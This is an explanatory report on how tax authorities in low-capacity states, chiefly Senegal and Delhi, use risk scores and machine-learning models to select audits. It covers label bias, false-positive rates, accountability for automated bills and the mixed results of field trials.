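# Risks and accountability of algorithmic tax enforcement in low-capacity states

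## Tax enforcement in states with few inspectors and little data

Algorithmic tax enforcement is a revenue authority's use of software to choose which taxpayers to examine, to value imported goods or to issue tax bills. A revenue authority is the public body that assesses and collects taxes and, in many countries, customs duties. In a low-capacity state, that body has few trained inspectors, patchy data and weak means of collecting what people owe. Capacity is a matter of degree, and there is no fixed list of such states. Software is appealing where inspectors can examine only a few firms a year, because it matters a great deal which firms they choose. But the same shortage of staff and records makes it harder to catch the software's mistakes.

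### From the tax return to the dispute

Most taxes are based on what taxpayers report about themselves. A firm files a return, a form on which it reports its sales, costs and profit and works out the tax due. *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2022) describes the procedures in Senegal, where a company files once a year for corporate income tax and owes 30% of its profits or 0.5% of its turnover (its total sales), whichever is larger. It also files every month for value added tax (VAT), which has a standard rate of 18%. The firm charges VAT on what it sells, subtracts the VAT it paid on what it bought, and sends the difference to the state. With sales of 100 and purchases of 60, it collects 18, deducts 10.8 and pays 7.2. A firm can lower this bill by understating its sales or inventing purchases.

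An audit is a check of such returns by an official called an inspector. Senegal has two main kinds. In a desk audit, one inspector works from the office, using the firm's returns and any outside information available. The firm may never learn of the audit unless the inspector writes to request something. In a full audit, a team visits the firm's premises after giving at least five days' notice. The team may request documents for up to 12 months, or up to four months if the firm's turnover is below 1 billion CFA francs (about $2 million).

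An inspector who finds something wrong sends the taxpayer an initial notice listing the irregularities and the penalties. The taxpayer has 30 days to answer, and the law treats silence as agreement, even when a trader doesn't answer because they can't understand the notice. The inspector then has 60 days to consider any answer and send a confirmation notice. This is in effect the assessment, the authority's formal statement of what the taxpayer owes. An order then goes to the collection unit, and the taxpayer must pay within ten business days. The taxpayer can appeal to the Minister of Finance or to a court, and an appeal may temporarily suspend payment.

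### What low capacity means in practice

Between 2013 and 2019, Senegal collected an average of 16.7% of GDP in taxes, below the 20% target of the West African monetary union to which it belongs. Bachas and colleagues report a tax gap, the difference between what the law should yield and what the state collects, of 23% for VAT and close to 63% for income taxes. Together these gaps come to about 9% of GDP. Senegal's VAT gap is smaller than those of many poorer countries, which often exceed 40%, according to the International Monetary Fund's *G20 Background Note on Enhancing Domestic Revenue Mobilization Through Strengthening Revenue Administration* (2025). Taxes amount to 13.0% of GDP in the IMF's group of low-income developing countries and 25.3% in advanced economies.

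The lack of information is a harder problem than the lack of inspectors. Inspectors can check a tax return against third-party data, which is information about the taxpayer from sources such as customs, banks, the treasury or trading partners. If customs records show that a firm imported goods worth 500 million francs but its return shows sales of 200 million, an inspector has reason to investigate. Bachas and colleagues joined Senegalese tax returns to customs records, state payments to suppliers, and lists of transactions that firms attach to their VAT returns. They had such data for only about 28% of taxpayers, and more often for large firms than for small ones. For the rest, both inspectors and algorithms have to rely mostly on what the taxpayers chose to report.

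Tax authorities in these states are also short of staff. The 2019 audit programme for seven Senegalese tax centres listed 1,298 firms, but inspectors had carried out only part of it by the end of the year. Authorities also do not always use the data they hold. *Harnessing AI and data for tax administration*, a guide for revenue authorities by Mittra, Siwale and colleagues, cites an analysis of Ugandan VAT returns that found discrepancies the Ugandan authority had not noticed. Buyer and seller had reported different values in 79% of the monthly records for pairs of trading firms.

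Developing countries differ from Senegal and from one another, so a tool that suits one tax authority may be useless to another. Mittra and colleagues place India at the highest level of their scale of digital maturity for fraud detection, and Delhi's tax office had years of VAT returns to train a model on. In Pakistan, the audit programme in force lost about $1,700 per audit, according to a Tulane University working paper summarised by the EU Tax Observatory. Ghana belongs to the IMF's low-income group, in which customs offices collect on average 37% of revenue, so import valuation matters more there than in rich countries.

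### Selection by inspectors' own judgement

Until 2018, Senegal relied on its tax inspectors' judgement to choose which returns to audit, a practice that economists call discretionary selection. At the start of each year, the head of the tax authority asked every unit for a list of proposed audits. For a full audit, inspectors filled in a standard form with the firm's audit history, turnover and profit margin. The unit's manager approved it, and a committee in the director-general's office settled the final programme, accepting most proposals and sometimes adding a firm after a denunciation. For desk audits, each inspector proposed firms to the unit's director without any particular guideline, and then audited those same firms. There was no formula for selection, but there were rules of thumb, such as leaving alone firms with low turnover or a recent audit.

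Tax officials in richer countries also use discretion in choosing whom to audit. Bachas and colleagues, citing a 2011 World Bank volume, report that British officials picked 55% of audit cases by judgement, 35% by risk scoring and 10% at random.

The case for letting inspectors choose which firms to audit rests on what Bachas (2018), in *Tax Audits under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, calls soft information, which is what inspectors know but no database holds. An inspector may know, for instance, that a shop with tiny declared sales has a queue outside it every Saturday. Bachas sets this against the potential for misjudgement, bias and corruption. An inspector who both selects a firm and examines it can spare a friend, harass a friend's competitor, or hint that a firm can pay to stay off next year's list. Such bribes leave few records, so nobody can say with much confidence how common they are.

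Whether tax officials' discretion works better than a formula depends on the officials. A World Bank blog post on Senegal's property tax argues that discretion helps where officials have specific knowledge of taxpayers, and backfires where their incentives differ from the government's aims or their performance varies. *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, reports that in a large field experiment in Senegal, audits selected by a risk score detected 47% less evasion than audits from inspectors' own lists.

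### Kinds of system

The software that authorities put beside this judgement, or in its place, varies a good deal in how much it settles.

A rule-based risk score, which determines less than other enforcement algorithms do, ranks taxpayers by how likely they are to have underpaid, or by how much. People write the rules, choosing the warning signs and how heavily each one counts. Senegal uses this type of score. The researchers who designed it with the tax authority first tried a machine-learning alternative. It predicted past evasion about as well, but inspectors would have found it harder to interpret, and digital records of earlier audits were sparse.

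In this setting, machine learning means training a model to set the weights from past cases. The model can detect patterns that nobody thought to write down, but it depends on what earlier inspectors examined and recorded, and an official may be unable to tell a firm why it ranks so high.

Network analysis maps who trades with whom, and tax agencies use it mainly to detect fake invoices. VAT allows a deduction for purchases, so some firms buy invoices for purchases that never took place from shell firms that exist only to issue them. Mittra and colleagues describe a model used in Delhi, where this fraud cost the government roughly $300 million a year. The model searched VAT returns for circular trading and impossible profit margins that human auditors could not easily spot. Because this method judges firms partly by their trading partners, a shopkeeper who once bought real goods from the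 wrong supplier can come under suspicion along with firms that bought fake invoices on purpose.

An automated assessment is a bill, a penalty or a block that software issues before an official has examined the case. An inspector may ignore a suggestion from a score or a model, but an automated assessment starts a deadline for the taxpayer. If software sent both of the notices that Senegalese inspectors now write, an unanswered letter could become a debt without any official having looked at the file. Mittra and colleagues call human oversight "non-negotiable" wherever a tool affects taxpayers' rights or liabilities. Yet the highest level of their maturity scale includes "real-time customs decisions" and China's automated valuation of goods, so an authority that followed the scale would move towards less oversight.

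Tax authorities mostly want generative AI, which writes text, as an assistant to summarise documents, draft replies to taxpayers or answer junior officials' questions about the law. Rwanda's revenue authority is exploring such a tool for training staff. These tools make no decisions themselves, but a wrong answer about the law can still reach a taxpayer in a letter signed by an official.

### How far adoption has gone

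The reported share of tax administrations that use AI depends on which countries are counted. The OECD's *Tax Administration 2025* (2025) reports that the share rose from 9% in 2016 to 69% in 2023, with another 24% putting AI in place. More than 170 administrations answered the survey behind the figure, but the report covers only the 58 that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, supports. In a broader OECD inventory of more than 100 administrations, 48.5% actively use AI, as quoted by Mittra and colleagues, who put the share in 2018 at 26%. Among members of the OECD's tax forum, the most common use is detecting fraud and evasion, and risk assessment accounts for another notable share, according to the OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026).

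The closest thing to a count of poorer states using AI in tax enforcement is a July 2025 survey of Commonwealth tax administrations by the International Growth Centre, a research organisation that works with governments in developing countries. The centre's post *How can AI help detect non-compliance and improve tax enforcement?* reports that half of the respondents use AI to detect fraud and about 30% have some form of automated audit selection. The number of respondents is unclear. The post refers to 25 administrations, while Mittra and colleagues, using the same survey, give 25 countries in one place and 41 in another. Their appendix says that the centre asked 46 administrations, of which 10 answered in full and another 25 in part, so half of the respondents could mean five authorities or seventeen. The appendix describes the results as "indicative rather than representative". Mittra and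 colleagues also count ordinary data analysis as "AI", so some of those authorities may only be comparing two databases.

No one has yet gathered Africa-wide evidence on readiness for AI. In October 2026 the African Tax Administration Forum, which has 45 member countries, and the non-profit Development Gateway announced a 12-month project to do so (Levanduski 2026, *Unblocking Domestic Resource Mobilization through AI Tools*).

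Togo has announced digital tax enforcement tools that are still at the planning stage. In late September 2026, its government approved a revenue strategy for 2027–2031 that includes scoring tools to identify taxpayers whose returns merit a check, links between the databases of different public bodies, and national servers for tax data (Togonews, 2026). Nearly 6 billion CFA francs (about $10 million) of the strategy's 10.5 billion would go to digital work. The Togonews headline is about AI tracking down fraudsters, but the article mentions AI only among the technologies under consideration. Electronic invoicing is further along. The finance law of December 2025 introduced it, according to Togo First's *Togo Introduces Electronic Invoicing and New Taxes in 2026 Budget* (2026), but a legal duty to issue electronic invoices does not by itself give inspectors a database they can search.

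Togo collected taxes worth 13.1% of its GDP in 2025, according to Togo First's *Togo’s tax ratio remains below regional benchmark at 13.1% in 2025*. The government wants to double tax revenue, from 1,043.7 billion CFA francs in 2026 to 2,109 billion in 2031, with evaluations in 2029 and 2031, as Togonews (2026) reported from a meeting of ministers and employers.

The table sorts some of these cases by stage.

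| Country | System | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Togo | Risk-scoring tools | Planned for 2027–2031 |
| Togo | Certified electronic invoices | In law since December 2025 |
| Rwanda | Language model for training staff | Under exploration |
| Paraguay | Trained model for customs inspections | Under study |
| India (Delhi) | Model for finding shell firms | Field-tested with the tax office |
| Senegal | Rule-based risk score | Chose about half of the audits in participating centres during an experiment |
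| Tanzania | Flag for mismatched VAT records | Available to tax officers |

### Four questions of accountability

Under the OECD's accountability principle for AI, data, processes and decisions should be traceable, and those who build and deploy a system should remain answerable for it. A taxpayer who receives a bill needs to know specifically who made the decision, on what grounds, who can correct it, and who pays if it was wrong.

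In a Senegalese desk audit under the old procedure, a named inspector makes the decision. The notice gives the grounds for the bill, but no document has to explain why the inspector chose that firm rather than another. The inspector can correct a mistake after reading the taxpayer's answer, and after that the minister or a court can. Most of the burden of an error falls on the taxpayer, who has to answer within 30 days, must pay an accountant even if the inspector clears the firm, and may have to pay the bill before anyone hears the appeal.

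A risk score makes it clearer why a taxpayer was selected but less clear who is responsible for the decision. The grounds for selection now exist in writing, as a list of indicators and weights that an outsider could check, although they are harder to state when the score comes from a trained model. Responsibility is divided among whoever set the weights, the customs clerk who entered the import record, and the inspector who opened the file, and each can blame the others. With an automated assessment, the taxpayer may have to find an official willing to take responsibility for the decision before anyone can correct it.

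Togo has begun setting up ways to correct mistakes before it introduces its scoring tools. Its finance minister has issued orders creating an administrative appeals commission and a separate commission for customs disputes, and the head of the national employers' council thanked him for both at the October meeting, Togonews reported.

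## How an algorithm chooses whom to audit

Senegal already has the kind of scoring tool that Togo is planning, and an official could recompute any firm's score with a spreadsheet. Delhi's model for finding shell firms was instead trained on past cases. Both methods rank firms, but they fail in different ways.

### Senegal's score in seven steps

To design the score, Bachas and colleagues drew on World Bank projects in Pakistan and Turkey, the work of Denmark's tax agency, and the IMF's recommendations to Senegal.

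The team first merged each firm's VAT, corporate income tax and payroll returns across the years and attached the third-party data. Those data list single transactions, so the team added them up into yearly totals for each firm. Some firms appeared in the third-party data for years in which they filed no tax return.

The second and third steps were to choose the warning signs. A discrepancy indicator flags a return that conflicts with third-party data, for instance when a firm declares lower sales than its imports and state contracts imply. An anomaly indicator flags a return that looks unlike those of similar firms, for instance when the profit margin is unusually low. The latest version of the score has four discrepancy and six anomaly indicators. The designers trusted the discrepancies more, because a low margin may only reflect a bad year or poor management.

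In the fourth step, the team sorted firms into peer groups for the anomaly comparisons. Bachas and colleagues describe these groups once as firms with the same activity and tax centre, and once as firms of the same sector and comparable size. The difference could matter because, if size means declared turnover, a firm that hides most of its sales is grouped with small firms, and its figures may look ordinary beside theirs.

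The fifth step turns each sign into a number. For a discrepancy, the formula ranks firms by the size of the gap and splits them into ten equal groups, worth from 1 to 10 points. For an anomaly, a firm gets one point only if it falls in the most extreme tenth. Because the points depend on rank, some firms always score high. Among 50 honest restaurants, the five with the lowest margins still get a point each. And if every restaurant hides half its sales, doing so looks normal.

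In the sixth step, the designers gave each indicator a weight according to their own judgement of its importance. The seventh adds up the weighted points for each year and then adds up four years, with recent years counting slightly more. As a formula:

*S* = Σ *r* × (Σ *w* × *D* + Σ *v* × *A*)

*D* is the value of each discrepancy, *A* is the value of each anomaly, *w* and *v* are their weights, respectively, and *r* is the weight of the year. The outer sum runs over the four years.

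This example uses two invented firms and invented weights. Each discrepancy has a weight of 2, each anomaly has a weight of 1, and missing data count as zero. The four years have weights of 1, 1, 1.1 and 1.2, which add up to 4.3. The first firm is an importer. Every year, the discrepancy with its customs records puts it in the ninth decile, and it has one anomaly, a low margin. The second firm is a restaurant that buys at the market and sells for cash, so no third-party data exist on it. It has all six anomalies every year.

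| | Importer | Restaurant |
|---|---|---|
| Customs discrepancy | 2 × 9 = 18 | No data, 0 |
| Other three discrepancies | 0 | No data, 0 |
| Anomalies | 1 × 1 = 1 | 6 × 1 = 6 |
| Score for one year | 19 | 6 |
| Score for four years (× 4.3) | 81.7 | 25.8 |

The restaurant scores 25.8, the maximum for a firm without third-party data, however much it hides. That is less than a third of the importer's score, and an importer with a gap in only the third decile and no anomalies would score the same as the restaurant. Most Senegalese taxpayers have no third-party data, so the same maximum applies to them. An authority could rank firms with and without third-party data on separate lists and audit some from each, but its inspectors would then spend part of their time on cases with weaker evidence.

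The team ranked firms within each tax centre and selected a pre-agreed number from the top. A committee then removed firms that had recently been audited and a few state-owned companies. In data from the 2019 programme, firms chosen by the formula had an average score of 1,618. Inspectors' choices averaged 175, barely above the 156 for firms chosen at random. Yet their audits detected more evasion, so the inspectors were evidently using information that the formula left out.

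Inspectors could see how the formula worked because they received a note listing the indicators. An inspector who opened a file on the importer could point to the customs records. Even a trained model would have raised detected evasion only moderately, according to *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats* (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026).

### A trained model for Delhi's shell firms

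The Delhi model looks for shell firms that sell fake invoices, known there as "bogus" firms. *Who is Bogus?* (Mahajan, Mittal and Reich, 2018) gives the example of a copper supplier that sells $60 worth of copper and should pay VAT on the full amount. It buys a false invoice showing $41 of purchases from a bogus firm, and now pays VAT on only $19. The bogus firm declares $40 of purchases and pays VAT on the remaining $1, so on paper it is a trader with a thin margin. The state taxes $40 less than it should, and the firms share the saving.

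Before the model, officials in the central office listed risky firms by a few signs: low VAT payments relative to turnover, high turnover, many revised returns or an invalid address. Inspectors then visited the premises, and the office cancelled the registration of firms that failed. These visits were sporadic because the authority had few resources, according to *Essays on Taxation in Emerging Economies*, a doctoral dissertation on Delhi's VAT. Bogus firms tended to have a middling ratio of VAT to turnover, which Mahajan and colleagues take as a sign that the fraudsters knew officials watched the extremes.

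The researchers used a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. A decision tree sorts firms by a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a firm pays VAT worth less than 1% of its turnover, or whether its suppliers sell mostly to unregistered buyers. The software picks the questions that best separate the known bogus firms from the rest. A single tree can easily learn patterns that appear only by chance in the cases used to build it. A random forest therefore grows hundreds of trees, each from a random draw of cases and with only a few variables to choose from at each question, and averages their answers. Some of the most useful variables in Delhi described the firm's trading partners, such as how much VAT its suppliers paid relative to their turnover, which a firm can adjust less easily than its own ratios.

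The software learns from labels, which are the known answers for past cases. Delhi's tax office kept no organised record of whom it had inspected, only a list of the firms whose registration it had cancelled. Of more than 300,000 firms, 538 were therefore known to be bogus and none were known to be honest. In *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning*, Mahajan, Mittal and Reich trained a model to tell firms that inspectors had caught from all other firms, which they provisionally treated as legitimate. They split the firms into parts, trained the model on all but one part, scored the firms in the part left out, and repeated this until every firm had a score. This way, the model never scored a firm whose label it had learned from. An uncaught firm with a high score resembled the caught ones and was worth a visit.

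Another difficulty was deciding whether a firm was bogus when it had filed many returns. The model scores each return separately and combines the results into one score per firm. An honest trader may have one strange quarter, but is less likely to have many in a row.

Of the 400 firms with the highest scores, 305 (76%) were known to be bogus. Nobody knew whether the other 95 were false alarms or frauds that no inspector had visited. The next 400 firms included 48 known bogus firms, and the 400 after those included 24. The 313,229 firms ranked below 2,500 included 132.

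In a stricter test, Mahajan and colleagues trained the model only on what the office knew in a given quarter, then counted how many of the model's top 400 firms the office later caught. At the best dates, it caught about 157, or 39%. The count was far lower at the latest dates, partly because officials had caught few further firms by the time the data ended. *Who's bogus?* (2018), the published paper on the model, gives a simulated estimate of $40 million for the revenue that the office could have recovered. In *Is Model Accuracy Enough?* (2024), Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues sent inspectors to firms that a similar model had picked in an Indian state. The model was accurate, but enforcement did not significantly increase.

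### What a model learns from past audits

A tax authority knows about evasion only among the taxpayers it has audited, and it did not choose them at random. This is called the selective labels problem. It distorts Delhi's one-sided labels because a firm's chance of being on the list of known bogus firms is the chance that inspectors visited it multiplied by the chance that it is bogus.

Suppose that 10% of scrap dealers and 30% of consultancies are bogus, and that inspectors visit 20% of the scrap dealers but only 2% of the consultancies. Known bogus firms then make up 2% of scrap dealers and 0.6% of consultancies. A model trained on these labels will rate scrap dealers as more than three times as suspicious, although consultancies are three times as likely to be bogus. If inspectors follow the model's ranking, they'll visit still more scrap dealers, and the next model will be trained on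 the results.

If inspectors had visited the same share of every group, the model's estimates would all be too low, but their order would be right. Standard methods for one-sided labels assume that known cases are a random sample of all guilty ones. *Botcha* (2021), a paper on detecting bots in web traffic, calls this assumption unlikely to hold in practice, and it is no more likely to hold for firms that officials chose to inspect.

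It helps to train the model on audits that found no evasion as well as those that did, because it can then compare evaders with taxpayers whom inspectors cleared. But the data still cover only audited taxpayers. If inspectors audit restaurants with low declared sales only when they have seen a queue outside, nearly all these audits will find evasion. The database records the low sales and the evasion but not the queue, so the model learns to predict evasion from low declared sales alone. It then flags every restaurant in the country with few customers, including those that report their sales honestly.

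In *Refining public policies with machine learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues propose a correction that needs no random audits. They used about 19 million Italian tax returns from sole proprietors and 257,701 audits. The Italian agency audits only about 2% of such returns and has five years to audit each one. A filed return doesn't change, so if the agency passed over a return in 2010 and audited it in 2012, the result shows roughly what an audit in 2010 would have found.

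The researchers trained a random forest of 1,000 trees to predict how much evasion an audit would detect. They then simulated dropping the 10% of audits with the lowest predictions and substituting the same number of returns with the highest predictions, chosen from those the agency had audited later. Detected evasion rose by 39%. Dropping the low-prediction audits without replacing them would have reduced detected evasion by only 3.1%.

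But inspectors chose the later audits too, and the method provides no evidence about returns that were never audited, which are the great majority. Battaglini and colleagues reply that the agency has no reason to save promising cases for later, when the firm may have gone bankrupt, and that late audits find about as much as others. This addresses the concern about timing but not the unaudited returns. In their more cautious simulation, replacing the worst tenth of audits with ones of average yield raises detected evasion by 6.5%. This smaller gain relies on the model only to identify bad audits, which is easier because the results of those audits are known. Even so, a tax authority needs several years of digital audit results to train the model, and Senegal's were sparse.

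Random audits are a better remedy. When a computer draws taxpayers by lot, the authority knows each one's chance of selection and can estimate evasion in the whole population. For its research audits, the US Internal Revenue Service draws separate random samples from different groups of taxpayers. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) uses these audits because they avoid the bias of audits chosen for risk. An authority can also combine random and targeted audits. In simulations for the same agency, *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) finds that making 10% of the sample random cuts the bias in the estimates by a factor of more than 2.5.

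Random audits take up inspectors' time and burden taxpayers whom nobody suspects. Senegal chose a small share of its desk audits at random. If 5% of firms evade tax, an authority would expect to find five evaders in 100 random audits. That is far too few to train a model, but it may be enough to show that a model has missed a whole trade. Random audits also cannot correct for evasion that inspectors miss. If a trader keeps no books and takes only cash, the audit may find nothing, and a model trained on that result will classify such traders as honest.

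### Choosing what to predict

Even with perfect labels, someone has to decide what the model should predict. It can be the probability that a taxpayer has evaded, the amount evaded, the amount the state can collect, or the tax the taxpayer will pay in later years. Three invented firms show how much this choice matters. Amounts are in millions of francs.

| Firm | Chance of evasion | Amount if evading | Expected evasion | Share collected | Expected recovery |
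|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 90% | 1 | 0.9 | 100% | 0.9 |
| Importer | 30% | 10 | 3.0 | 20% | 0.6 |
| Builder | 50% | 4 | 2.0 | 80% | 1.6 |

A model ranks the shop first if it predicts the probability of evasion, the importer first if it predicts the amount evaded, and the builder first if it predicts recovery. All three rankings are correct, so testing for accuracy cannot show which one an authority should use.

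The probability of evasion is of little use for choosing whom to audit where nearly everyone evades. *Optimizing Policy Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2024) reports that 80% of the firms audited during three years of fully random audits in Pakistan were evading. That figure is open to doubt, because *A Bird in the Hand* (Best), which also studied a random audit programme there, reports that only a third of audits detected unpaid tax. Best also finds that the authority recovered 22% of the unpaid tax it detected, which is a strong reason to separate the amount evaded from the amount recoverable.

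In Italy, 7% of audited taxpayers appeal, and another 37% neither pay nor appeal in time. *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning* (Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the Italian study, reports that non-payment becomes more likely as the evaded amount grows. A model that selects for large sums will therefore send inspectors to many people who won't pay. When the researchers trained a second model to predict recovered tax, the same swap of audits raised recovery by 29%.

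For the second model, however, they counted recovery as zero whenever a taxpayer appealed. This was a cautious choice for a study, since appeals take years. But an authority that used the model to select audits would tend to pass over the kinds of taxpayers who appeal and concentrate on those who pay without contesting the bill. Some of these people may owe less than they were billed but be unable to afford an accountant. This could happen without anyone intending it, and a minister who asked only for more revenue might never find out.

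Later compliance is harder to predict, because the authority has to estimate what a taxpayer would have paid without the audit. Lacoste and Farooq could do so because Pakistan's random audits let them compare audited taxpayers with similar ones who had escaped by chance. They combine the effects in a ratio:

cost to taxpayers per unit of net revenue = (*R* + *B*) ÷ (*R* − *C*)

*R* is the extra tax that the audits bring in, immediately and in later years. *B* is the burden on taxpayers, such as accountants' fees and lost time, and *C* is what the audits cost the authority. If an audit brings in 100 francs, places a burden of 10 on the taxpayer and costs the authority 20, the ratio is 110 ÷ 80, so taxpayers lose about 1.4 francs for every franc the state gains. *R* can be negative if an audit drives a firm out of business and the state loses the tax the firm would have paid.

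A later version of *Optimal Audit Targeting with Machine Learning* (Lacoste and Farooq, 2026) finds that choosing audits for their long-run effect does better than choosing them for immediate recovery. But Best finds no sign that Pakistani firms respond to the probability of an audit. Until researchers explain this disagreement, training a model on future behaviour would be risky for a low-capacity authority.

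The label may also fail to match anything the law can punish. The International Growth Centre's *Intelligent taxation and AI* attributes part of the disappointing result in India to this problem, since the models there learned from proxies for fraud that only loosely matched violations on which officials could act. Senegal's formula also involves a choice of target, but its designers did not have to state it because it is implicit in the weights they chose by judgement.

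### How many flagged firms are honest

A model can catch most evaders and still be wrong about most of the firms it flags. Suppose that an authority has 10,000 firms on its register and that 5% of them, or 500, are bogus. The model flags 80% of the bogus firms, which makes 400 true flags, and misses 100. It also flags 5% of the 9,500 honest firms, which makes 475 false positives, that is, honest firms under suspicion. Its precision, the share of flagged firms that really are bogus, is

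400 ÷ (400 + 475) = 45.7%.

Suppose a model correctly classifies 80% of bogus firms and 95% of honest ones. If 5% of 10,000 firms are bogus, the model flags 400 bogus firms and 475 honest ones, so its precision, the share of flagged firms that are bogus, is about 46%. Precision is this low because there are 19 times as many honest firms, so a small error rate among them produces many false flags. If only 1% of the firms were bogus, the model would flag 80 bogus firms and 495 honest ones, and precision would fall to 14%. If 20% were bogus, precision would be 80%. A tax authority with selective labels doesn't know the true share of bogus firms, so it can't work out the precision in advance.

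A precision of 46% may be quite good for choosing inspections. An inspector who picked firms at random would find a bogus one in 5% of visits, so the model makes each visit about nine times as productive. An authority with staff for only 200 visits can start at the top of the model's list, where precision is usually higher, as it was in Delhi. A visit can also clear an honest firm, because the inspector sees its shop, stock and staff. The harm depends on the kind of audit. A firm may never notice a desk audit, but a full audit in Senegal can last up to a year.

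The same list would do much more damage if it were used to send bills. Software can send 875 bills as easily as 200, so a shortage of staff no longer limits the number of mistakes. For 95% of the bills to go to bogus firms, a model that catches 400 of them could flag at most 21 of the 9,500 honest firms, an error rate of 0.2% instead of 5%. Nobody visits the shop before the bill goes out, so the owner has to prove the model wrong. Under a rule like Senegal's, which treats 30 days of silence as agreement, if a third of the 475 honest firms wrongly billed failed to answer, about 158 would owe tax on a fraud they had nothing to do with.

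## What field trials found when algorithms chose the audits

Even with an accurate list of suspect firms, inspectors still have to open the files, find the unpaid tax and make the firms pay, and they might have caught the same firms without the list. Two field trials measured what happened when inspectors received such lists, one using Senegal's risk score and the other using a model for finding shell firms in an Indian state. A study of Pakistan used real audits to simulate a policy that the tax authority there has not tried.

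### Senegal's two lists

From 2018 to 2020, Senegal's tax authority filled about half of its audit programme in the participating centres with firms that inspectors had proposed, and most of the rest with the firms that ranked highest on the risk score. Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the audits selected by the score than the ones they had proposed, and the score-selected audits detected 47% less evasion, according to revised results that Brockmeyer and colleagues published in early 2026. The score-selected audits were also less cost-effective and did not reduce corruption.

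*Audit Selection Under Weak Fiscal Capacity*, a design registered by Bachas, Brockmeyer and Sarr (2018), had inspectors propose their cases first, without knowing which firms the score would pick. The researchers then took the same number of firms from the top of the ranking. The two lists overlapped little in the first year, sharing 16 of 317 full audits and 33 of 798 desk audits. Over three years the programme totalled 947 full audits and 3,526 desk audits, and a computer drew about a tenth of the desk audits at random.

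Inspectors chose the firms on one list and the score determined those on the other, so firms were not randomly assigned between the two. Within each office, a computer randomly divided the desk audits selected by the score and those selected at random among the inspectors. It also randomized the order in which each inspector was supposed to work. The experiment therefore compares how the two lists performed when the same officials handled both. It does not show how well either list would perform if every inspector put equal effort into every case.

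There is reason to think inspectors did not fully follow the trial's design. Their spreadsheets labelled the cases chosen by the score or at random as "New methods", so they could tell which firms they had not chosen themselves. The director-general signed an instruction to follow the set order, but the researchers could not enforce it, as Bachas and colleagues report in the 2022 version of the study. Inspectors also audited many firms that were on none of the selection lists. These made up about 2,070 of the roughly 2,800 desk audits started in the three years, and 419 of the 887 full audits.

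### Why the estimate changed

The size of the gap between the two lists has moved a lot from one version of the study to the next.

| Version | Score's audits compared with inspectors' own | Evasion detected |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 (preliminary) | 4 points less likely to be started | Similar, among audits started |
| 2024 | Less likely to be conducted | Similar |
| September 2025 | 18 points less likely to be conducted | 89% less |
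| Early 2026 | 17 points less likely to be conducted | 47% less |

The 2022 version relied on incomplete audit results while the team was still copying outcomes from paper by hand. Better data may explain why a gap in detected evasion appeared between Bachas and colleagues' 2024 summary and the September 2025 version. It is a less obvious explanation for the second change, from the 89% they first reported to 47% a few months later.

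The revised abstract gives no reason for the change. It may be connected to a World Bank review, since reviewers were rerunning the study's code during those months. By 30 January 2026, on the third submission, they had reproduced every table and figure in the main text of the paper by Bachas and colleagues. Their report mentions no error behind the earlier number. The review confirms only that the code produces the published numbers from the team's data, so a badly chosen measure would also pass.

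The choice of measure could account for a shift of this size. Suppose that inspectors complete 57% of the audits they selected themselves and 40% of those selected by the score, and that every completed audit finds 30 million francs. The score's list then yields 30% less. Economists often analyse such sums on a logarithmic scale to keep a few huge cases from dominating the results, but zero has no logarithm, and some audits find nothing. The registered plan included a common substitute, the inverse hyperbolic sine, which can handle zeros but gives results that depend on the unit of money. In this example, the estimated fall, converted back into a percentage, is 95% if the sums are in francs and 50% if they are in millions of francs. It is only a guess that something like this happened in Senegal, and outsiders cannot test it because the tax records are confidential.

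Both sets of figures are still in circulation. The version of the paper that Bachas and colleagues issued through the Centre for Economic Policy Research, a European network of economists, gives 89%, while the World Bank's version gives 47%. The revised number is better to cite, but readers can be more confident in the direction of the result than in its size. The score's list did not detect more evasion than the inspectors' list in any version.

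### Time, bribes and a better algorithm

Audits selected by the score were quicker but less cost-effective, and figures from the 2019 programme show how this can happen. Inspectors spent an average of 19 days on each audit the score selected and 41 days on each one they selected themselves. Among the audits they started, 31% of the score's selections ended in a bill or penalty, against 57% of their own, and the typical final bill was about 19 million francs against 30 million. That makes roughly 305,000 francs per day of work on the score's selections and 420,000 on the inspectors' own. This is a rough calculation from preliminary data for one year, and it leaves out whether the firms ever paid.

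To learn about corruption, the team surveyed about 750 firms in the Dakar region, most of them recently audited. It had planned to ask about bribes, gifts and attempts at collusion. Firms have good reason to keep quiet about all three, so a survey may miss a real change. But the lack of an effect is also plausible, because the score limited inspectors' power to choose firms without reducing their power over the audit itself, including the negotiation over the final bill. In the office for lawyers, notaries and doctors, the confirmed amount in a full audit averaged 57% of the initial notice. Many of those reductions were surely fair, but a bribe would be easy to hide among them.

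The trained alternative was a random forest, according to *README*, the guide to the code by Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025). It would have raised detected evasion only moderately. Senegal's inspectors never worked from its list, so the researchers could only check which of the audits with known results the model would have ranked higher. The estimated gain therefore leaves out firms that inspectors had overlooked altogether, and it does not account for the loss that would follow if inspectors left the model's cases unopened.

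### Accurate flags without more enforcement in India

Barwahwala and colleagues sent inspectors to firms that a trained model had flagged as non-existent, and excluded a randomly chosen group of firms from these inspections. Because the exclusion was random, any difference between the two groups in cancelled registrations or recovered tax could be attributed to the inspections. The model was accurate both in simulations and in the field, but the inspections did not significantly increase cancellations or the amount of tax recovered.

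A hypothetical example shows how both findings can be true. Inspectors visit 100 flagged firms, find that 70 do not exist, and cancel their registrations. Another 100 flagged firms get no visit, but over the same period the office cancels 65 of them through its ordinary work, perhaps because they have stopped filing returns. The model's precision is 70%, but the visits added only five cancellations. A test of accuracy alone cannot measure that added effect because it has no unvisited group for comparison.

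Barwahwala and colleagues studied the department's operating procedures and attributed the disappointing result to selection bias and institutional friction. High precision can hide the harm from selection bias. A model trained on past catches is best at finding the kinds of firms that officials already know how to catch, and whose registrations they are most likely to cancel anyway. A less accurate model that pointed to an unfamiliar kind of fraud might add more to what officials already catch.

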